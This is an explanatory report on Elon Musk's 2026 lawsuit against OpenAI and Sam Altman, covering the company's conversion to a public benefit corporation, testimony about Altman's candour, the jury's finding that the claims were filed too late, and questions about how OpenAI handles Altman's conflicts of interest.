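# The trial testimony about Sam Altman and the scrutiny of OpenAI's planned IPO and his personal investments

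## OpenAI, Musk's lawsuit and Altman's financial position

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Sam Altman, one of its founders, is its chief executive. In the spring of 2026, Altman faced questions about his honesty and his money. Elon Musk, another founder, had taken him and the company to trial, and Republican politicians were asking about the fortune he holds in other businesses, some of which deal with OpenAI. OpenAI, which investors had valued at $852 billion, was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

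A conflict of interest exists when someone who makes decisions for an organisation could gain personally from them. This is common among executives with outside investments and is not in itself misconduct. Altman plainly has conflicts of interest. His opponents also make the unproven accusation of self-dealing, which means misusing a position of trust to steer the organisation's business towards his own profit.

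### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a form of AI better than humans that nobody had yet built, would benefit all of humanity. Musk was its biggest early backer.

Altman traced the turn towards profit to 2017, when OpenAI's software beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he testified that this success convinced the founders that they needed far more computing power, and therefore far more money. They discussed a for-profit arm that August and September. According to Altman, Musk accepted the idea but wanted most of the equity and control of the new entity; Musk said his control would be temporary, but Altman did not believe him. The talks failed, Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million,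 and he left the board in February 2018. Other donors did not fill the gap. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge that OpenAI had hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million.

In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary and began selling stakes in it. The subsidiary capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. Microsoft became the most important of these investors, putting in $13 billion over the following years.

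OpenAI adopted its present structure on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The change removed the 100-fold limit, and every owner now holds ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings on that day: 26% for the foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. The foundation's stake was then worth about $130 billion. The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

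The foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, who belong to a coalition of nonprofits critical of the change, note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that this power comes from a special class of stock. The foundation could therefore sell its entire 26% financial stake and still choose the company's board. But the foundation's own board has nearly the same members, and Altman sits on both.

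Whether the charity got a fair price is also in dispute. Aguilar and Bracy object that no independent appraiser confirmed the value of what the nonprofit gave up in exchange for its 26%. OpenAI answers that the foundation's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously, and that the company spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both offices approved the deal. When Musk's lawyer suggested in court that OpenAI could have relied on philanthropy, Altman replied that he did not believe he could get $200 billion into a nonprofit that way.

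### What Musk claimed

Musk sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, OpenAI itself and Microsoft in 2024. In a court filing of 10 April, OpenAI (2026) said that Musk's original pleading contained 26 claims, and that four remained for trial against OpenAI's side. Musk dropped the two alleging fraud days before the trial opened. That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a separate claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach.

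Breach of charitable trust means that people who held assets for a charitable purpose used them for something else. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, Musk had to establish that his exchanges with Altman and Brockman around OpenAI's founding had created a formal charitable trust, and that the two men had violated it by restructuring OpenAI so that the nonprofit board no longer had sole control of the business. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" when she refused to block the conversion before trial. Unjust enrichment means that someone has kept a benefit, at another's expense, that in fairness they should give back.

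OpenAI responded that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. Its lawyers argued that Musk knew of the for-profit plans and sued because he could not have control of the company.

Musk's donations were large for a young lab but much smaller than the sums in the lawsuit. He testified that he gave roughly $38 million in quarterly payments and office rent, compared with an initial pledge of $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman said Musk provided 28% of the nonprofit's funding between 2015 and 2020.

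### Why the reported sums differ

Some news reports put Musk's demand at $134 billion, some put it at $150 billion, and others describe the amount as unspecified. Only the $134 billion figure has a published calculation behind it.

In January 2026 Musk's lawyers filed a notice seeking $65.5 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.3 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft, based on the work of an economist, C. Paul Wazzan, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026). The two upper figures total about $134 billion. For OpenAI's part, Wazzan multiplied the value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk, which he put at 50 to 75%. At the $500 billion valuation of the time, a 26% share is worth $130 billion. Half of that is $65 billion, close to his lower figure. Three-quarters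 is $97.5 billion, so his upper figure must assume a somewhat larger nonprofit share. The result depends heavily on the portion credited to Musk, and OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Wazzan's estimate of it.

On 7 April, in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) gave up any award for himself and asked the court to return "all ill-gotten gains" to the OpenAI charity. The notice contains no sum, which is why the Associated Press wrote of an unspecified amount. Wazzan's January calculation no longer matched the request, because it covered what the nonprofit should pay Musk and the nonprofit was now to receive the money. In response, OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that Wazzan had admitted not analysing wrongful profits by any other OpenAI defendant, including Altman.

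The $150 billion figure is harder to trace. Reuters' *Elon Musk's trial against Sam Altman reveals power struggle for OpenAI* attributed it to "a person involved in the case", and other outlets repeated it through the verdict. A rise in OpenAI's valuation after January might explain the increase over $134 billion, but Wazzan's method applied to a valuation of $852 billion would give a top figure of nearly $230 billion. The $150 billion figure is probably best treated as an informal estimate, the $134 billion as the top of a formal demand that Musk later replaced, and the amount he was seeking when the trial began as unspecified.

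Besides money, Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and both Altman and Brockman from their posts in the company. He also sought a permanent order holding OpenAI to its founding commitments on safety and open research. Most fundamentally, in his lawyers' words, he wanted the court to unwind the for-profit conversion. OpenAI replied that California law lets only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general seek a director's removal, and that Musk was none of these. Ten days before jury selection, the judge also questioned whether she had the authority to grant what Musk requested, as Atkins (2026) reported in *'Constantly Shifting'*.

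Musk also had a business interest in the outcome. In 2023 he launched a competing AI company, xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX was planning its own IPO during the trial. The April notice lists xAI's corporate entity as a plaintiff alongside him. In 2025 he had made an unsolicited offer of $97 billion for control of OpenAI. OpenAI argued throughout that the suit was an attempt to damage a competitor. MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) reports that Musk responded by pledging to take no award for himself, xAI or any fund he controls. xAI would still gain an advantage if a court broke up OpenAI.

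### Altman's salary, shares and outside fortune

Altman draws a small salary from OpenAI and holds no shares in it directly, whereas founders who run large technology companies usually own a large stake. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that he is worth $4 billion, a fortune he built through venture investments before and during his time at OpenAI. Musk's lawyers showed a document in court listing his stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. These stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, and most of that was in Helion Energy, a company trying to build a fusion power plant. If both figures are roughly right, about half of Altman's fortune is in the nine companies.

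This arrangement changes Altman's incentives. If OpenAI paid too much to a supplier in which its chief executive had invested, a chief executive with a large stake in OpenAI would bear part of the loss through his own shares. Altman would gain as an investor in the supplier and lose very little as an owner of OpenAI. But he also held no OpenAI stock directly that he could profit from when the company dropped its limit on returns. Musk's demand that Altman and Brockman hand over their equity therefore affected Altman mainly through the outside deals, which Musk's lawyers called self-dealing. Altman testified that he disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of the decisions they affected.

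Altman has an indirect interest in OpenAI through a fund of Y Combinator, the startup incubator he was running when he co-founded the lab. The fund owns a stake in OpenAI, and Altman is a limited partner in the fund, which means he shares in its gains without managing it.

The interest matters mostly because of Altman's sworn testimony at a US Senate hearing on AI regulation in May 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered that he was "paid enough for health insurance" and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." At the trial, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that Altman had not told the Senate about the Y Combinator fund. According to TechCrunch's *Who trusts Sam Altman* (2026), Altman conceded the omission but said the meaning of being a passive owner of many venture funds was "well understood". Molo asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy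 was a very sophisticated investor.

Altman's Senate answer was true of shares in his own name, but it was not a full account of his financial interest. A listener who knew nothing about venture funds would have had no reason to suspect that he held an interest through one. Kennedy had asked about his income, and Altman brought up equity himself.

Altman also testified that he never received any money from the OpenAI Startup Fund, which he temporarily ran as general partner. He said he took the role because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and appointing anyone else would have triggered adverse tax consequences.

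### Timeline

Questions about Altman's candour predate the lawsuit. OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned five days later, after employees protested. The events described below all took place in 2026.

- **April:** The Wall Street Journal publishes an article on Altman's personal investments.
- **27–28 April:** The trial opens in federal court in Oakland, California, with jury selection on the first day and opening statements on the second.
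- **8 May:** The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform asks Altman for information on OpenAI's policies for preventing conflicts of interest.
- **12 May:** Altman testifies, and Musk's lawyers show the list of his holdings. On the same day ten Republican state attorneys general ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that reviews what companies tell investors, to scrutinise OpenAI's documents ahead of the IPO.
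- **18 May:** The jury, whose role is advisory, finds that Musk sued too late. The judge agrees and dismisses his claims, with no ruling on whether they had merit.
- **8 June:** OpenAI confidentially files a draft S-1 with the SEC, the registration document that a company needs for an IPO.
- **12 September:** Altman says that OpenAI will not go public in 2026. An IPO now would come at an "ill-advised moment" given concerns about AI safety, he tells Fortune, as Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports.

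## What witnesses said about Altman's honesty, and what the verdict decided

Musk's claims depended on what OpenAI's founders had promised in its first years, but his lawyers spent much of the trial on whether Altman tells the truth. Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) noted that no decisive document or contract had emerged, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers remarked that the case depended on whom the jurors believed. OpenAI's side denied making the promise Musk described, so Musk stood to gain if the jury distrusted Altman.

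Criticism of Altman's honesty came mainly from his former colleagues Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. All four were at OpenAI or on its board when the board fired him in November 2023, and most of their criticism concerns the period before that. Jurors saw some of the testimony as recorded depositions (sworn questioning held before a trial). The judge told them to treat a deposition just like live testimony, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, a daily log from the courthouse.

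### Mira Murati and the safety review

Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer and briefly replaced Altman as chief executive after the firing. She now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Jurors watched her recorded deposition on 6 May.

Murati's most specific allegation concerned the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews new models before OpenAI releases them. She said Altman told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, as she understood it, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO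 Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

Murati knew firsthand what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but she relied on Kwon for what the lawyers had decided. If Kwon's account was right, Altman's statement was false. It would be a lie only if Altman knew it was false, and he could have misunderstood his lawyers.

Her other answers were broader. Asked whether she had found Altman candid and truthful by the autumn of 2023, she said "Not always". She also agreed that he had undermined her in her job and set executives against one another. The lawyers worded the questions and her replies were short, so these answers are better evidence of her overall opinion of Altman than of any particular act. News reports differ on whom she accused of causing chaos. Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* attributes a chaotic workplace to Altman, while Bloomberg reports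 that she recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives.

Murati nevertheless backed Altman's return in 2023. Particle reports that she believed the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. While he was out, Altman texted her to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." In *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Field (2026) judged that Murati's exhibits "mostly confuse her own story" of the firing. Her support for his return does not contradict what she said about his honesty, because she could distrust him and still think the company would collapse without him.

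### Ilya Sutskever's memo

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist and sat on the board that fired Altman. He testified live on 11 May 2026. Lawyers had questioned him under oath on 1 October 2025, and the published parts of the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contain much more detail than the news reports of his live testimony.

In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the board's independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. He sent the memo by disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because, he explained in the deposition, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He also wrote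 a critical memo about Greg Brockman.

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a year of collecting evidence, but Sutskever's deposition suggests a somewhat different sequence. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had not been planning it, because it was not feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. The independent directors, probably through D'Angelo, then asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. The year may therefore be closer to how long he had wanted Altman gone than to how long he spent on the memo.

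The weakest part of the memo is its sourcing, and OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy went through it with Sutskever almost page by page. He said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had also relied on her for his claim that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. She was relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Murati was also his source for the claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, which he did not check with Brockman.

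One section of the memo accuses Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's view of the deployment safety board, and Eddy identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo during questioning. This appears to be the episode that Murati described to the jury. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, and he realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review. Asked why he had not approached the people named elsewhere in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him. He said he had "fully believed" Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

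Some of the memo came from Sutskever's own experience. He said Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run, which Sutskever considered lying. Without the exact words, it is hard to tell whether Altman deliberately lied or told each man what he wanted to hear, although the second would also give colleagues reason to distrust him. Sutskever also complained in the memo that Altman was indecisive. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions.

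Sutskever later said he regretted his "participation in the board's actions", and he voted to reinstate Altman, but his sworn statements do not suggest that he had backed away from the memo. He told Eddy that the process had been "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. When she asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view on the safety-review episode, he said no. In court in May he confirmed the memo's main accusation and said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. His regret seems to concern the firing and its consequences. During the crisis, executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and Sutskever did not think that letting the company be destroyed would serve its mission.

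Ilya Sutskever's financial interests are mixed. He testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025, and that he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him reason to avoid harming the company, but he also runs a competing AI startup, Safe Superintelligence. On balance, his testimony about Altman seems to go against his financial interests, which makes it more credible, but his sincerity cannot make up for claims he never checked.

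### The directors who fired Altman

Toner and McCauley were two of the directors who removed Altman, and both lost their seats when he returned. In video testimony shown in the second week of the trial, Toner expanded on the board's public complaint about his candour and said his removal had no single cause. The Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026) quotes her as saying that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" related to "his honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight. She said the decision began when Sutskever confided his own concerns.

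McCauley also gave the jury her account of the firing. The phrase news outlets most often linked to her was a "toxic culture of lying". In KTVU's log, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used the phrase while questioning Altman and presented it as her accusation. Altman replied that he was not aware of it "in those words". That morning the judge had reminded jurors that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts, so the exchange is poor evidence of McCauley's exact wording.

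Both women knew firsthand how Altman dealt with the board but knew less about daily life inside the company. Sutskever said in his deposition that before the crisis he had not interacted with either of them often, and that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met.

Toner also had a dispute with the company's management. In October 2023, the month before the firing, she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea. On the weekend after the firing, the remaining directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive of them and that he was very unhappy about it.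 The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

OpenAI's lawyers used this history to suggest that the directors had shown poor judgement or divided loyalties. The history is a fair reason to examine Toner's account closely, but she could have favoured a rival's approach to safety and still been right that Altman misled her.

### Altman's answers, and the directors who defended OpenAI

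Altman testified live on 12 May. Musk's lawyers had decided not to call him, so he appeared for the defence and his own side questioned him first. Asked about the accusation that he had stolen a charity, he said it was difficult "to wrap my head around that framing" because he and his colleagues had created one of the largest charities in the world. Of his firing, he said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and that he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings.

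Molo began the cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. He gave the same answer when Molo asked whether the jury should believe him, and when pressed, he said he was not going to tell the jury what to think. Altman said he did not think he had misled people he did business with. Molo asked whether those people would agree, and Altman said he could not answer for them.

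Molo then confronted Altman with the testimony of his former colleagues. Altman disputed Molo's description of it and asked to see the testimony. He acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" with the board and a large difference of opinion. He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

Altman's answers were careful, as a witness facing a hostile lawyer has good reason to be. But the directors also alleged a breakdown of trust, and the disagreement is over who caused it. In KTVU's log, Altman answers the charges with general denials and does not give his own version of the conversation with Murati about the safety review, which would have been the most useful reply to her testimony.

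Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers also cited criticism from earlier in Altman's career. When Molo tried to bring up Ronan Farrow's New Yorker profile, which centres on Altman's trustworthiness, the judge quickly stopped him, according to Tech Brew. Altman's lawyers later filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, finished testifying shortly before Altman took the stand. He supports Altman, but his knowledge of events differs from the accusers' because he joined the board after the firing and did not witness the disputed conversations of 2023. He could speak about Altman's later conduct and about the review of the firing, which he and the economist Larry Summers oversaw. They hired an outside law firm, WilmerHale, for the review. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said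 he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, though he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

The same is true of Jeremy Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who joined the board in August 2024. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, and that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. If he is right, his testimony is reassuring about OpenAI from 2024 onwards, but it does not contradict Murati.

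### The evidence against Musk

OpenAI's lawyers attacked Musk's credibility just as directly. In 2023 he wrote on social media that he had donated $100 million to OpenAI, but in his deposition he put the figure at $38 million. Confronted with the deposition, he told the court, "I was mistaken."

The jury also heard evidence that Musk had once wanted for himself much of what he now condemned. Altman testified that Musk first suggested taking 90% of the equity in a for-profit company and later asked for less, but always for a majority. When his co-founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Altman said, Musk answered that perhaps it should pass to his children. The jury had only Altman's word for that conversation. Other evidence came from Musk's own emails. He had wanted Tesla, his car company, to acquire OpenAI, and he wrote that he would try to move people from OpenAI to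 Tesla. He asked an ally to stay active inside OpenAI to "keep info flowing". Sutskever, who was not a friendly witness for Altman, said Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me".

Shivon Zilis, who worked at Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, joined OpenAI's board in 2020. According to Brockman's testimony, she had not disclosed her relationship with Musk and had told Brockman it was platonic. He and Altman persuaded other directors to let her stay, and she left when Musk started his own AI company. Having so close an associate on the board would also have made it harder for Musk to argue, in the dispute over whether he had sued in time, that he had no means of knowing what OpenAI was doing.

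Musk conceded that running an AI company for profit creates a safety risk and that his own company, xAI, has the same risk. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, said that at a 2018 staff meeting he told Musk his plan to race towards AGI was reckless, and Musk called him a "jackass". Molo's side brought out that Achiam holds more than $50 million of OpenAI stock. With the jury out of the room, the judge called the whole trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit company in the same field, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

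OpenAI says on its website that Musk is motivated by jealousy, regret at having walked away and a wish to derail a competitor. Altman also spoke of jealousy in court. Musk's business interest is documented, but the jealousy is his opponents' interpretation. Neither motive would make his claims false, since a competitor can have a valid legal complaint.

### Which accounts support each other

In closing arguments on 14 May, Molo told the jury of Altman, "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win," as Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports. Eddy, arguing for the other side, said that no document and no other witness supported Musk, while every other important witness supported Altman.

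Eddy's claim is strongest on what Musk was promised. Brockman testified that he never heard anyone commit to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit or heard Musk attach a condition to a donation. Brockman was a defendant with a stake of about $30 billion, so his testimony alone would be weak evidence. But Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, also said he had not heard of any conditions.

She went too far in saying that no document supported Musk. In 2015 Altman wrote to him about a "pure play" nonprofit, and in September 2017 he wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman's private journal was worse for the defence. In a November 2017 entry, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, he acknowledged that the founders could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit if they were planning to turn it into a benefit corporation months later. The judge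 cited the entry in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial. These papers show that the founders told Musk they favoured a nonprofit and that at least one of them had private doubts, but they do not amount to a promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit forever.

Eddy's claim does not hold for Altman's honesty with his colleagues, because four former insiders testified against Altman on that point. But their accounts are not fully independent. Murati gave Sutskever most of his screenshots, Sutskever took his concerns to the directors, and Toner said the process that led to the firing began when he approached them. The accusation about the safety review appears in both Murati's testimony and Sutskever's memo, but Murati is the source in both cases.

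The best-supported accusation is that Altman told different people different things and set executives against one another. Murati described this from her own experience, as did Sutskever in the episode with Pachocki. Toner's complaint that Altman was not candid with the board also does not rest entirely on other people's accounts, because she and the other directors dealt with him themselves.

Only one witness supports the safety-review allegation, but documents could confirm or refute it more easily than the other allegations. OpenAI should have a record of whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the deployment safety board. Messages between Altman and Kwon, or sworn testimony from Kwon, could show what the lawyers advised and whether Altman knew it. Neither side had much reason to pursue this at trial, because the alleged falsehood was not one of Musk's legal claims. The judge also repeatedly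 stopped both sides from presenting evidence on AI safety or arguing about it at length.

The testimony as a whole makes it likely that several senior colleagues had really stopped trusting Altman by the autumn of 2023, and that he had given at least some of them reason to. It is much weaker evidence that he deliberately lied on any particular occasion.

### The verdict of 18 May

Molo had told jurors that OpenAI could not win if they disbelieved Altman, but they did not have to decide whether they believed him.

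The court had divided the case into two phases, according to Local News Matters. In the first, the jury considered whether Musk had proved his claims and brought them in time. In the second, the court would decide the consequences, including any money awarded. The nine jurors were advisory, so the judge would use their answers as guidance but make the decision herself.

The verdict form had eight questions, and those about the statute of limitations came first. This is the legal deadline for bringing a claim, and a claim that misses it fails however strong it is otherwise. The limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Counting back from Musk's filing in 2024 gave a cut-off date for each claim, which The American Bazaar lists:

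| Claim | OpenAI's side argued that any harm came before |
|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | 14 November 2021 |

Musk therefore needed to show that his grievance arose after these dates. He testified that he had not considered Microsoft's investments of 2019 and 2021 a breach, because the for-profit company was still under the nonprofit and investors' returns were capped. He said the breach came with Microsoft's $10 billion deal, which he learned of in late 2022 and the companies announced in 2023. When his lawyer asked why he had not sued in 2018, he said that thinking someone might steal your car is not the same as someone stealing it.

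Musk also said his suspicions developed in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. The Ringer (2026) found this unconvincing because old tweets, emails and term sheets suggested that he had held the same view years earlier. OpenAI's lawyers said the nonprofit had spent his donations long before the limitation period began. Eddy argued that any charitable trust had ended by September 2020, when Musk's contributions stopped.

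The jury began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May. At 10:23, during a hearing on possible remedies, the judge received a note announcing a verdict, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors had unanimously found that both claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had been filed too late. They did not need to consider the claim against Microsoft, because it depended on the other defendants' liability.

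The speed of the verdict is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence on other issues. Because the jurors found the claims untimely, they could stop after two questions instead of working through the rest of the form.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the finding and dismissed all the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft, with a short written ruling to follow. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

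Several reports described the outcome too broadly. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026), for example, first describes a verdict that the defendants "did not breach" a charitable trust, then explains that jurors answered only two of the eight questions. The jury did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether anyone had violated it, whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly, or whether Altman was honest. Nor did it decide OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", the argument that Musk's misconduct in trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should bar him from relief.

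The jury rejected Musk's account of the timing, either because it did not believe him or because it thought he should have realised sooner. If the verdict reflects on anyone's credibility, it is therefore his. But both sides made broader claims. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk said Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and that the only question was when they did it.

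### Musk's appeal

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Despite its headline, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports only that he announced he would appeal.

Musk is right that nobody ruled on the merits, but that alone does not give him grounds for an appeal, because courts enforce deadlines even against claims that might have succeeded. Goldman reports that the judge suggested an appeal could be difficult because when the deadline passed was a question of fact. Appeals courts generally defer to the trial court on facts and look mainly for legal errors. The Ringer notes that both sides had agreed to the verdict form in advance, which probably makes it hard for Musk to object to the order of its questions.

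As of early December 2026, there was no reported ruling from the Ninth Circuit in Musk's case, and the dismissal stood. In August, xAI asked the same court to revive a separate lawsuit accusing OpenAI of poaching engineers to obtain trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). A decision in that case would not settle whether Musk sued too late over OpenAI's conversion. If he won his own appeal, the case would most likely return to the trial court, which would still have to resolve the claims of breach and enrichment.

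## OpenAI's rules for handling Altman's conflicts of interest

The trial ended without a ruling on Altman's outside investments. Altman says in his defence that he discloses his conflicts and stays out of the decisions they affect. This defence works only if the board knows what he owns, and in 2023 some directors thought the board did not know.

### The complaint of the 2023 directors

Altman has personal stakes in hundreds of startups, many of which he acquired while running Y Combinator. Some of the directors who fired him in November 2023 felt they did not know enough about these stakes to tell whether he had invested in a company he was recommending to OpenAI. In an 8 May letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article saying that his lack of disclosure "made it impossible to understand" how he might benefit from deals he pursued for OpenAI.

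The committee overstates this complaint's role by presenting it as the reason for the firing, since Toner testified that there was no single cause. The complaint does seem to have come up in court, as *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* includes the directors' concern about undisclosed conflicts of interest in its account of McCauley's testimony.

WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the firing, attributed it to a loss of trust between Altman and the board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the firing did not result from concerns about product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and business partners. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary does not mention his personal investments. The findings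 are consistent with the directors' complaint, because a chief executive's private holdings are separate from the company's finances, and directors who felt uninformed about them would have had a reason to lose trust.

### The audit committee and the unpublished policy

After Altman's return, a new board made an audit committee responsible for reviewing the conflicts of interest of all directors and officers, including Altman. The committee is a group of directors who also oversee the accounts.

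In March 2024, OpenAI announced WilmerHale's findings and said it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. The policy gets one line in the announcement's list of improvements, which also includes new governance guidelines and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. BusinessLIVE's *OpenAI board backs return of Sam Altman* (2024) noted that the board gave few details. Altman rejoined the board on the day of the announcement.

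The evidence that OpenAI has a conflict-of-interest policy is stronger than the evidence of what the policy requires. In November 2025, Altman signed the nonprofit's 2024 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, under penalty of perjury. According to the return, the nonprofit had a written conflict policy, required its officers, directors and key employees to disclose relevant interests every year, and regularly monitored and enforced compliance. Tax law does not require charities to have such a policy.

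These yes-or-no answers do not show whether Altman must declare a stake before talks with a company begin, whether he may take part in the talks, or what happens if he breaks the rules. Yearly disclosure alone would also be a weak safeguard for someone who invests as often as Altman, because a new stake could go undeclared for months. A good policy would require him to report new investments as he makes them.

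From its founding, OpenAI stated in its tax filings that any member of the public could review its conflict-of-interest rules. According to DailyAI, when the magazine Wired asked for records in early 2024, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix replied that the company's practice since 2022 had included "not publicly distributing additional internal documents", and described this as in line with industry standards. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the strengthened policy with the one it replaced. The House committee has asked for every version since 2015.

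### What Altman meant by recusal

Altman testified that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Molo asked what that meant in practice, Altman said his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to the technology news site GeekWire.

A chief executive can influence a deal well before anyone approves it, by proposing a partner whose competitors may never be considered or by vouching for that partner. Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and said he also vouched for the company. Directors who know little about fusion have good reason to rely on a chief executive who has followed the company for years, but Altman's financial interest in Helion comes from that same history.

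Negotiation matters even more because it settles most of the terms. By the time a deal reaches the board, directors may only be able to accept or reject it, without knowing what a tougher negotiator would have obtained. Altman owned Reddit shares when he took part in OpenAI's talks with the company. He testified that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. According to Reuters, he added that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms, and he called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

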